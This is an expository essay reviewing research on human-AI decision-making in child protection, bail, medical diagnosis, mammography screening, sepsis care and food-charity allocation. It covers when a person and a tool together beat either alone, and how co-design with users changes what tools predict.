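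The study can't show which overrides were right, because it did not track what happened to the children. It also took place soon after the tool was introduced, and the workers knew that researchers were recording them. When teams see the score may also matter. In Douglas County, they looked at it after their initial discussion, whereas in the trial by Grimon and Mills, teams looked at it after hearing the allegation and before deliberating, so the score had more chance to influence their discussion.

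Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied another large western county, where, because of technical limits, teams could see scores in morning meetings but not in the afternoon. They report that access to the scores reduced investigations of low-risk families, had no effect for higher-risk families, and mattered less over time.

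This is weak evidence. The abstract describes a comparison of morning and afternoon meetings before and after the tool was introduced, but Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge that unreliable timestamps made this comparison impossible. After the tool was introduced, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, the opposite of what one would expect if scores mainly prevented investigations. Morning and afternoon teams also received somewhat different cases. Vaithianathan's research centre develops tools of this kind.

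They also found that the scores predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did. But teams have to apply a legal standard to the current allegation, which the score leaves out, so this comparison again doesn't measure how well workers do their job.

### Why courts and child protection may differ

Judges in the bail study had little private information. They usually decided before the hearing, based on a report that listed the tool's inputs and some other facts about the defendant. The hearing took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. Child-protection teams, by contrast, hear a new allegation about the family, which the tools in Colorado ignore by design. Grimon and Mills suggest that this omission helped workers see what they could add.

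The decisions also differ in what they can achieve. Jailing a defendant prevents a missed court date, so a good ranking by risk is most of what a judge needs. Investigating a family may achieve little if the county visited a few months ago. In the Colorado trial, 30% of the children with the highest score had been the subject of an investigation in the previous year. A worker who closes such a report may accept the tool's risk score but doubt that another visit would help.

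Working in groups may also help, since a colleague can challenge a bad reason for an override. Grimon and Mills could not test this because teams made every decision in their trial.

The results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared judges who had scores with the scores alone, and the judges mostly did worse. Grimon and Mills compared workers who had scores with workers who did not, and found that the scores helped. Judges might also decide better with scores than without them. They did respond to the tool, and their release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where its recommendation switched from release to detention. Comparing people with the scores alone is harder in child protection. State law requires investigations of some families with low scores, so Grimon and Mills could not run a trial in which the tool decided by itself.

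## When do a person and a tool together beat either alone?

The Colorado trial showed that child-protection workers did better with a score than without one. Complementarity is harder to show, because the person and the tool together must also do better than the tool alone. Medicine has more evidence on this than child protection, since a doctor and a tool can read the same scan separately and somebody can usually establish the right answer.

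### Settling disagreements

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) works out exact conditions for complementarity, which it calls synergy, and checks them against seven clinical studies. In each study, doctors gave a first answer on their own, saw the tool's answer, and then gave a final answer. Each of the three answers can be right or wrong, so every case fits one of eight patterns.

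The table shows the counts for two of the studies. In one, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans. In the other, clinicians used an examination of the bowel to judge how active a patient's ulcerative colitis was. Both studies used simulated answers from the tool.

| Doctor's first answer | Tool's answer | Final answer | Knee MRI | Colitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 947 | 2,933 |
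| Right | Right | Wrong | 11 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | Right (rightly held out) | 202 | 494 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (wrongly switched) | 21 | 141 |
| Wrong | Right | Right (rightly switched) | 46 | 174 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (wrongly held out) | 238 | 345 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | 52 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | 182 |

Imagine that doctors never change an answer the tool agrees with. The pair's final answer then differs from the tool's only where the doctor held out against it. The pair gains a case each time the doctor was right to hold out and loses one each time the doctor was wrong. Similarly, the final answer differs from the doctor's first answer only where the doctor switched. So

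pair's accuracy − tool's accuracy = P(rightly held out) − P(wrongly held out)

pair's accuracy − doctor's accuracy = P(rightly switched) − P(wrongly switched)

A doctor and a tool together do better than either alone exactly when, in cases where they first disagree, doctors who keep their own answer are right more often than not, and so are doctors who switch to the tool's answer.

In the knee study, the radiologists switched from a wrong answer to a right one 46 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 21 times, so the tool's advice raised their accuracy slightly, from 76% to 77%. When they disagreed with the tool and kept their own answer, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, which left them less accurate than the tool alone, which was 80% accurate. The radiologist, the tool or both were right in 95% of cases, so handling disagreements better could have raised accuracy much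 further.

Clinicians in the colitis study passed both tests. When they disagreed with the tool and kept their own answer, they were right 494 times and wrong 345 times. When they switched to the tool's answer, they were right 174 times and wrong 141 times. Clinicians using the tool reached 84%, compared with 83% for clinicians alone and 80% for the tool alone.

That small gain may not all be due to the tool. Clinicians got 70 more cases right with the tool than they had at first, but only 33 of those came from cases where the tool had disagreed with them. The other 37 came from cases where the tool had agreed with them and they changed their answer anyway, 52 times for the better and 15 times for the worse. They may have made those changes because they looked at the case again, which might have helped as much without a tool.

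The next table gives the results for all seven studies.

| Study | Doctors alone | Tool alone | Together | Rightly held out | Wrongly held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
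| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

In three of the seven, doctors and the tool together beat either alone. The largest gain, for spinal X-rays, comes from seven orthopaedists and only 12 images. Working alone, the doctors were slightly more accurate than the tool in all three successes and less accurate in the other four.

Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap" and warn that people who rely heavily on a strong tool will stop correcting it. But in the four failures, doctors rejected good advice about 6 to 11 times as often as they followed bad advice, which suggests that the problem was too little reliance on the tool.

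This may be partly because all seven studies asked for the doctor's judgement first, and doctors who had committed themselves to an answer may have been reluctant to drop it. Campagner and colleagues suggest asking in this order to keep people thinking for themselves, which could help where people follow a tool too readily.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

If doctors handle disagreements with a tool badly, a hospital might prefer a fixed rule, such as following the doctor or the tool, whichever is more confident. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proved that no such rule is safe in general.

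Peng and colleagues assume that the person and the tool each give a probability and that both are calibrated. For example, of the patients to whom the doctor gives an 80% chance of being ill, 80% are ill. A rule turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no. Peng and colleagues showed that unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, there is at least one situation in which it is less accurate than either the person or the tool alone.

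An invented example with 100 patients shows how this can happen.

| Doctor's probability | Tool's probability | Patients | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 | 20 |

The doctor and the tool are both calibrated. The doctor gives 50 patients a 0.8 probability of being ill, and 40 of them are. The doctor gives the other 50 a probability of 0.4, and 20 of them are ill. The same is true of the tool. If each classifies patients above 0.5 as ill and those below it as healthy, each gets 70 of the 100 right.

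When they disagree, one party gives a probability of 0.8 and the other gives 0.4. The first is more confident, because 0.8 is further from 0.5. Following the more confident party means calling all 20 disputed patients ill, although none of them is, and this rule gets only 60 patients right. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.6 for the disputed patients and leads to the same 20 mistakes.

But calibration describes how reliable the doctor is across all patients given a probability of 0.8, not among those for whom the tool's prediction differs. A hospital with records of both sets of predictions and the patients' outcomes would notice that the disputed patients are healthy. It could call them healthy and get 80 patients right, more than the doctor or the tool alone. Deferral algorithms depend on such records.

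Rules can also work if the parties' errors are independent, which is why a majority vote of many jurors can be more accurate than any one of them. But we can't assume that a doctor's errors and a tool's are independent, because the same unusual scan may mislead both.

The theorem allows one exception. If one party is certain and calibrated, following it is always safe, because a calibrated prediction of 100% is never wrong. A prediction of 95% isn't enough, since it may be far less reliable when the other party disagrees. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest putting one party in charge and letting the other overrule only obvious errors, such as the one in Meehl's broken-leg example.

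The theorem doesn't show that complementarity is rare. A hospital that averages its doctors' predictions with its tool's may do very well. But it needs evidence from its own cases, because a doctor and a tool that each predict well alone may not predict well together.

### Two meta-analyses

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine experiments with different tasks, it expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores.

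People with a tool did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). As in the clinical studies, the result depended on whether the person or the tool was better alone. The pair beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the tool, but fell short of the tool by 0.54 when the tool was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, with a tool that was right 73% of the time in each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the tool. In identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the tool. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the tool. This fits the results, but the experiments didn't test it directly.

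Showing people an explanation or the tool's confidence made no significant difference to whether the person and tool together beat either alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the tool's output. Only three experiments gave the person and the tool separate parts of the task, which is too few to show whether that works better.

The same researchers have since repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI, which includes chatbots and image generators. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included a score for the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). That interval overlaps the one from 2024,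 so the two analyses don't show that the shortfall has grown.

In the new analysis, pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to investigate further, because those experiments may have differed in other ways too. They also checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. They left out simple predictive models, so the 2024 analysis is more relevant to risk scores like Allegheny County's.

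### How radiologists misweigh advice

An experiment with professional radiologists helps explain why good advice can achieve little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, varied whether radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information about the patient that the AI lacked. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not.

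Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they had seen for themselves.

A radiologist who always treats an AI's estimate as independent of their own will be too sure when the two agree for the same reason. Suppose half of a group of patients have pneumonia, and the radiologist's and the AI's estimates for one patient are both 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the estimates were based on different signs, the radiologist could multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, a chance of 94%. But if both were based on the same shadow on the X-ray, the AI's estimate would add nothing and the chance would still be 80%.

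Giving the AI too little weight is harmful when the radiologist and the AI disagree, because the radiologist stays too close to the original opinion. Radiologists in the knee study were similarly reluctant to change their minds. When they were wrong and the tool gave them the right answer, they kept their own answer 84% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is best to assign cases either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued for such a "division of labor", according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

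### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

MASAI, the largest trial of dividing work between people and software, randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to one of two methods. In the standard method, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

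*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore shows that screening with the software is not much worse on this measure, but does not show that it is better.

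Screening with the software found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% under the standard method, with the same rate of false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that radiologists had 44% less reading to do and screening detected 29% more cancers.

These percentages imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, a difference of about 1.4. Interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

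MASAI is good evidence that software and radiologists together can do as well as two radiologists, with much less work for the radiologists. It doesn't test whether the two together beat either alone, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the software alone. It also can't separate the benefit of sorting the mammograms from the benefit of pointing out suspicious areas.

MASAI's arrangement avoids some of the difficulties in the earlier experiments. The software's score determines how much attention a mammogram gets, so part of the software's value doesn't depend on radiologists weighing its advice correctly. A radiologist still reads every mammogram, which makes the arrangement more cautious than the one Agarwal and colleagues recommend.

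### When the tool is much better than the doctor

Many of these experiments used tools about as accurate as their users, but recent systems are often far better. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that asks questions and orders tests one step at a time. It correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

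Much of this ability comes from the underlying general-purpose models. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases with only a short prompt. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes an earlier study in *Science* in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors on tasks that included diagnosing real emergency patients from Boston.

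A gap this large makes complementarity much harder to achieve. Suppose that a doctor is right in 36 of 100 cases and a tool in 83, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The doctor will be right and the tool wrong in about 6 cases, and the tool will be right and the doctor wrong in about 53. Even if the doctor keeps all 6 of those right answers, the pair will do worse than the tool if the doctor also keeps more than 6 of the 53 wrong ones. If the doctor rejected the tool's answer as often as the radiologists in the knee study did, the pair would get about 44 cases right. Real doctors would probably defer more often to a tool they knew to be so good.

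If the pair settled every disagreement correctly, they would get 89 cases right, so the doctor could still add something. The gain may be smaller in practice, because a case that is hard for one is often hard for the other. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) treats the correlation between the two parties' errors as central, because two parties that make mostly the same errors can correct few of them.

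To beat the tool alone, the doctor must overrule it in more cases where only the doctor is right than cases where only the tool is right. As the tool improves, there are fewer cases where only the doctor is right, so the doctor has to be more selective about overruling it. The pair can still become more accurate, because the doctor is getting better advice. In both meta-analyses, people gained more from a tool that was better than they were. An agency may therefore see its staff improve every year while they fall further behind the tool.

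Microsoft's comparison doesn't show how close doctors are to this point on a ward. It compared the system with doctors working alone and didn't test doctors using it. It also left out the specialists and medical teams who usually handle such hard cases. The questions and answers were simulated in writing, and Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* notes that the software could supply an answer when a patient's file lacked one.

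The simulation also removed what may be the doctor's main advantage, which is seeing and hearing things at the bedside that never reach a file. Agarwal and colleagues found that contextual information helped radiologists. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to the system. UA.News reports that the study will compare the system's recommendations with doctors' decisions. To test whether doctors and the system do better together than either alone, it would also need doctors who decide with the system's help.

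### Reasons other than accuracy

If a tool is more accurate alone than with a person, accuracy is not a reason to keep the person, but there may be other reasons. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation. When it is ruled out, the useful comparison is between people with the tool and people without it, as in the Colorado trial. A tool can be well worth having even if a person using it is never more accurate than the tool alone.

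Letting people make the final decision for these other reasons can lower accuracy. In the hotel-review experiment, accuracy was four percentage points lower when people made the final decision than when the tool decided alone. That difference matters little for hotel reviews, but in medicine it could mean missed diagnoses, and a hospital should be able to explain how patients benefit from having a person decide.

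*Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluations should cover such benefits directly, by asking whether people can trace who contributed what to a decision and defend it afterwards, and whether users still exercise judgement or have become "rubber-stampers". A doctor who approves everything the tool recommends adds nothing to its accuracy and probably cannot really answer for the result.

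An official can also sometimes remain responsible without deciding every case, by hearing appeals or checking a sample of decisions. Whether that is enough depends on what the official is there to provide. A parent facing an investigation, for example, may reasonably want to be heard by someone with the power to stop it.

### A goal or a piece of evidence?

Researchers disagree about how much the shortfall in complementarity matters. Jain (2025), in *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking*, calls it "a core systems failure" and blames training that teaches AI systems to give good answers by themselves. Jain proposes training them to reason with a partner. In Jain's example, an AI assistant notices that a physics student draws correct diagrams but gives wrong explanations. It suggests to the teacher that the vocabulary may be confusing the student, and the teacher and assistant test that idea together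 instead of the assistant prescribing a worksheet. Turchi and colleagues also want to close the gap, but they look for solutions in the whole setting of a decision as well as in the AI.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that complementarity shouldn't be the standard for judging a pair. Their clearest argument concerns a tool that never makes a mistake. No pair can beat it, so complementarity is impossible, yet a doctor who always follows it is part of a perfectly reliable process. A pair can also be complementary but unreliable. If a person is right 40% of the time, a tool 45% and the pair 50%, the pair beats both but is still wrong half the time.

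They add that an average can hide worse results for some groups of patients, and that a tiny gain counts as complementarity however much time it takes. Nobody can observe complementarity when a decision is made, because calculating it requires knowing the right answers.

Ferrario and colleagues treat past complementarity as evidence that a way of working is reliable. If a patient has to decide whether to accept a diagnosis that a doctor and a tool reached together, it helps to know that such pairs have done better than either alone, because this suggests that each has been correcting the other's mistakes. But the patient would also want to know whether the method has been tested on similar people, whether the tool has changed since, and whether someone monitors the results.

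The argument about a perfect tool also applies to tools that are much better than their users, and Microsoft's results suggest that such tools may become common. Making complementarity the goal could then lead a hospital to prefer a weak tool that its doctors can improve on to a strong one that they can't. Jain's proposal is still a valuable way to raise the pair's accuracy, even if the pair doesn't beat the AI alone.

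Ferrario and colleagues also want evidence that the prediction is about the right thing and not a poorly chosen proxy. At the Allegheny hotline, for example, a screener and the tool together could predict removals better than either alone and still overlook hungry children.

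## What designing with users changes

One way to avoid a poorly chosen target is to involve screeners and the families they screen in designing the tool. Their involvement could change what the tool predicts and which parts of the decision it handles, or only its interface.

### The steps of co-design

Co-design means that the people who will use a tool, or whose lives it will affect, help decide what it does instead of only commenting on a finished version. It grew out of participatory design, which began in Scandinavia in the 1960s as a way to give workers a say in planning their jobs. At a child-protection hotline, a project might go through five steps:

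1. Designers watch screeners take calls and note what they look up and whom they ask.
2. They map the decision: who decides what, when, with which information, and what can happen next.
3. They show screeners rough prototypes, often just sketches, which cost little to throw away.
4. They revise the target. If screeners need to know whether a child is safe this week, the team looks for a recorded event that is closer to this than removal within two years.
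5. They pilot the tool on real calls and measure what happens to decisions and to children.

The fourth step takes a lot of work because a new target requires new labels, a new model and new checks, whereas a designer can redraw a screen in a few days.

### How data scientists choose targets

*Measurement as Bricolage* reports interviews with 15 data scientists in education and health care about how they had chosen targets in past projects. Most had started with the data they had and adjusted the target until it was good enough, and few had set a goal first and then collected data to measure it.

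The data scientists wanted a target that matched the goal but was also easy to predict, simple to explain, and usable at other sites, and that required few resources to collect. They were often stricter about how well the target could be predicted than about how well it matched the goal. One used a fixed cutoff, an AUC of 0.7, to decide whether a project should continue. Nobody described a similar cutoff for the match with the goal, which is harder to put into one number.

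Switching to a target that is easier to predict can move a model away from its goal. One data scientist wanted to predict complications of diabetes and started with heart disease, but it proved hard to predict. The data scientist switched to kidney function, which was closely related to blood measurements the model already used as inputs. Accuracy improved partly because the model was now predicting something close to its inputs. The data scientist accepted this because the project was only meant to demonstrate a method.

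Experts in the field sometimes helped correct a target. A data scientist working on animal health needed a rule for deciding from the records which pets had a disease such as diabetes. Vets couldn't state such a rule, but they could say when a draft rule had misclassified an animal. The data scientist and the vets went through 20 to 30 rounds of drafting and checking.

Involving colleagues could also make a target worse. Another data scientist had combined several measures of students' engagement with a learning product. Software engineers and product managers distrusted the result when it contradicted what they believed about their new features, so the data scientist went back to a single measure that was easier to defend but probably less valid.

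The researchers suggest that teams set minimum standards for every criterion before they start, so that they don't gradually lower the standard for validity to gain accuracy. The interviews rely on participants' memories of their own projects, and the researchers recruited participants through their professional networks. The interviews are still useful evidence that developers change targets, often for reasons that have little to do with the tool's users.

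### Ten ideas for the Allegheny hotline

In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues asked 12 of the hotline's screeners and supervisors about ten possible changes to the Allegheny tool, seven of them illustrated with sketches. The researchers brought three ideas to their first visit and added the others later, partly from workers' suggestions. Some workers didn't have time to discuss every idea. The table lists the five ideas for which the researchers report clear counts.

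| Idea | Workers who expected it to help at least somewhat |
|---|---|
| Let workers remove or add facts before the tool computes a score | 8 of 8 |
| List the facts the tool used beside facts it couldn't use | 6 of 8 |
| Point out facts the worker may have overlooked | 6 of 7 |
| Show what happened in similar past cases | 6 of 9 |
| Give workers feedback on their own past decisions | 4 of 6 |

The strongest objections were to showing similar cases. One supervisor asked, "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." Others worried that the comparison would repeat old biases, or that the software's measure of similarity would miss what mattered. These objections apply to the whole tool, because every score depends on what happened to earlier families with similar records. But screeners also draw on their experience with earlier families, so comparison itself can't be the whole problem.

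Workers were divided about a curve showing the range of scores a family might plausibly get. Some said they would look only at its peak, and one expected it to be confusing. The workers were more interested in warnings about unusual or missing information. One screener remembered a child with serious behavioural problems who had received a low score. The child had been treated in another county, so the treatment was missing from the data.

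Two workers didn't want to know how their past cases had turned out. They feared managers would use the information against them, and one said there was already too much to worry about. Their fear is understandable, but without feedback, screeners can't learn which of their habits lead to mistakes.

The most popular idea was to let workers control the inputs. They wanted to leave out dead relatives, or a father's time in jail ten years ago. They also proposed safeguards, such as showing the supervisor both scores and requiring a written reason for the change.

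Letting a screener remove facts from the score could correct real errors, but it could also make the tool repeat the screener's opinion. Suppose the score disagrees with the screener on 20 of 100 calls, and the screener removes facts until the score agrees on 15 of those 20. Disagreements fall to 5 whether or not the screener was right about the 15. The tool would seem more sensible to the screener but would be less able to catch the screener's mistakes. Counting the workers who like an idea therefore doesn't show whether it would improve the tool or only make the tool agree with them more often.

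The interviews did cover what the tool should predict. When the researchers asked how to measure a good decision, one supervisor proposed counting only removals and new reports within 90 days, because later events often have causes that no screener could foresee. A screener pointed out that removal can be a good result for a child in severe danger, although the county investigates partly to avoid it. Kawakami and colleagues recommend designing targets with workers. They say that if an agency wants its tool to change how workers decide, it should work out with those workers which decisions need improving.

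Nobody in the study trained a model on the 90-day target, but developers probably could, since about 3,000 of the discretionary calls from 2010 to 2019 led to a removal within three months. This target would be closer to the immediate danger that screeners say they are judging. A model trained on it would still give low scores to hungry children whom no court would remove.

### A sepsis tool that suggests tests

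One redesign in medicine went further and changed what the software does. In *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) interviewed five doctors and a nurse who dealt with sepsis in their daily work. All six ignored their hospital's sepsis software, the Epic Sepsis Module, which computes a risk score from a patient's electronic record and sends an alert when the score is high.

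They gave several reasons. The alerts came too late, because the module needs data and a new patient has almost none. Two said it often sent an alert after a doctor had already diagnosed sepsis and started treatment. One emergency doctor estimated that relying on it would put the department three to four hours behind. The module also produced many false alarms, and hospital policy required staff to respond to each one. It could show how much each factor had contributed to a score, but only one of the six knew where to find this.

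The clinicians also said they couldn't tell from a score what to do next. They described their work as four steps: form hypotheses about what is wrong, gather data, test the hypotheses, and decide. The module addressed only the last step, where they felt they needed the least help. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the module's fundamental problem was that it competed with the doctor.

The interviews don't fully support that ranking of the problems. Late and inaccurate alerts would be reason enough to ignore the module, and several clinicians asked for an earlier prediction. They might have welcomed an alert that was early and usually right, even if it addressed the final decision.

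The researchers then built a prototype called SepsisLab. It forecasts the risk of sepsis over the next four hours, shows how uncertain the forecast is, and lists the laboratory tests that would reduce the uncertainty most. If p is the predicted probability of sepsis, the software recommends tests when

−p·log(p) − (1 − p)·log(1 − p)

is above a set threshold. This quantity, called entropy, is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is 0.5.

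To choose the tests, the software fills in the missing results with plausible values many times and records how much the prediction varies. It then repeats this with each test's result fixed at one plausible value after another, to estimate how much variation would remain if that result were known. In an invented example, the predictions for a patient have a standard deviation of 0.20. Knowing the patient's lactate level would reduce this to 0.08 on average, and knowing the white blood cell count would reduce it to 0.15, so the software would list lactate first. Before ordering a test, a doctor can click on it to see how much the result is expected to narrow the forecast.

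On past hospital records, the model had an AUC of 0.79 with none of the laboratory results, 0.90 with all of them, and 0.89 with only the 9.6% that the software selected. However, the records contain only tests that a doctor ordered, so they provide little evidence about the value of tests that nobody considered.

After the redesign, the software predicts what will happen in the next few hours and estimates how informative each test would be, while the doctor makes the diagnosis.

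There is much less evidence that designing with users improves care. The same six clinicians each tried the prototype for about half an hour, using the records of ten past patients. They all liked the forecasts and the test recommendations, and some said the prototype felt less like a competitor. But they were judging a design based on their own complaints, in front of the people who had built it, and nobody measured whether they diagnosed sepsis earlier or more accurately. One doctor said of the tests the model might recommend, "I will order those labs." That would be a problem if a test made the model more certain without changing the patient's treatment.

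### Giving doctors data instead of a diagnosis

Richard, Mayag and colleagues (2020) were developing a system with the hospitals of Lyon for use in ordinary consultations. In *What does it mean to provide decision support to a responsible and competent expert?*, they propose that software give doctors the data they need about a patient when they need it, and leave the diagnosis to the doctor. They argue that software which recommends a diagnosis, or prescribes the steps towards one, intrudes on the judgement of someone who is competent to make the decision and responsible for it.

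Here, as in SepsisLab, the doctor keeps the final decision. But SepsisLab suggests collecting new data, whereas Richard and colleagues want to make better use of what the hospital may already have on file. Relevant information can be hard to find in a long electronic record, so showing the doctor the right page at the right moment could help.

The builders of such a system would still have to decide what "the data they need" means. If they trained it on what doctors looked up in similar consultations, it would be an imitation model that predicts which facts a doctor wants to see, and it would leave out facts that doctors tend to overlook. In the heart-attack study, the doctors of some high-risk patients apparently never thought of a heart problem. A risk score might have helped those patients, but a tool that shows doctors what they usually ask for would not have.

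### Testing a redesign on doctors' decisions

Another group working on sepsis first asked doctors what they wanted and then measured their decisions. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed six intensive-care teams and had 25 doctors think aloud while using several prototypes. The prototypes offered eight kinds of information, including unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done, and a recommended plan. They concluded that such tools should focus on decisions where doctors have a lot of discretion and, in complex cases, offer insights that add to what doctors already know.

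That suggests giving the software a different job, but the software turned out to be weak at it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examined a model that recommends fluids and drugs to support blood pressure. The model looks up the 100 most similar past cases and recommends the treatment after which the fewest patients died in hospital. Across 6,928 patients, the researchers estimated that the model's recommendations were better than the treatments doctors had chosen. That advantage disappeared when the plausible treatments differed widely or many of the patient's readings were abnormal.

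They then gave 228 American critical-care doctors descriptions of up to six complex cases. Each doctor saw one of three kinds of advice, all based on the same model, and decided one case without advice. Five specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand, without seeing the model's output.

| Advice | Doctors chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
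|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, although the researchers had expected the less prescriptive formats to protect doctors from bad advice by leaving them room to think. No format differed significantly from having no advice, but the single recommendation came close (p = 0.077).

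Doctors given a single recommendation often adjusted it. When it was poor, they tended to choose a similar treatment, such as the same amount of fluid with a different choice of drugs, and that treatment was often good. Sivaraman and colleagues think that an unexpected recommendation made doctors look at the case again. But doctors may have benefited only because the poor recommendations in these six cases were close to good ones. Doctors also became more likely to adopt the exact recommendation (26.8%, up from 8.0%), with no clear difference between good and poor recommendations.

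Asking doctors what they liked would have given a partly correct answer. Many of those who were shown options to avoid said they would rather know what to do, and that format had the worst results. But the earlier research had wrongly favoured less prescriptive advice.

The experiment measured decisions on written cases, not patients' survival, but it is much stronger evidence than interviews about a prototype. It shows that screen design can matter a great deal. Every format used the same model, yet the share of top-rated choices was 13 percentage points higher with the best format than with the worst. The prediction target was also the same throughout, so the experiment can't show what a better target would have achieved.

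### Voting on who gets the food

At a food charity in Pittsburgh, the people who took part in designing a decision-support tool also decided what it should aim for. 412 Food Rescue collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff decided where each donation went, and one person sometimes made more than 100 of these decisions a day. They often chose whatever was convenient, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with the charity for a year on software to rank the possible recipients of each donation.

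The researchers could not determine the right ranking from any recorded outcome. Sending food to poorer neighbourhoods helps people in greater need but means longer drives for volunteers, so someone has to decide how much extra driving is acceptable. The researchers recruited 23 participants from the staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations.

Each participant saw pairs of possible recipients and chose which should get a donation. The software used these choices to estimate how much weight the participant gave to each fact about a recipient. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), which reused the data, lists eight such facts, including travel time, poverty in the area and the number of weeks since the last donation. Participants could also write down their own weights, compare the resulting model's decisions with those of the estimated model, and pick the model that represented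 them better.

For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the recipients, and the software combines the rankings with the Borda rule. With three recipients, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. Suppose five participants rank a nearby shelter, a school programme and a distant pantry:

- Two volunteers rank them shelter, school, pantry.
- One staff member ranks them school, pantry, shelter.
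- Two recipient organisations rank them pantry, school, shelter.

The school gets 6 points, the pantry 5 and the shelter 4. Only one participant put the school first, but it wins because nobody put it last. The result also depends on who takes part. If three more volunteers joined and voted like the first two, the shelter would win with 10 points against 9 for the school.

In a test on records of past donations, the combined model distributed food more fairly than the staff had, without making journeys longer. Participants trusted it, and building the models exposed inconsistencies in the staff's decisions. Only 15 participants completed all the individual sessions, and nearly all the participants were white. The people who eat the food did not take part, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how the charity worked.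 Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

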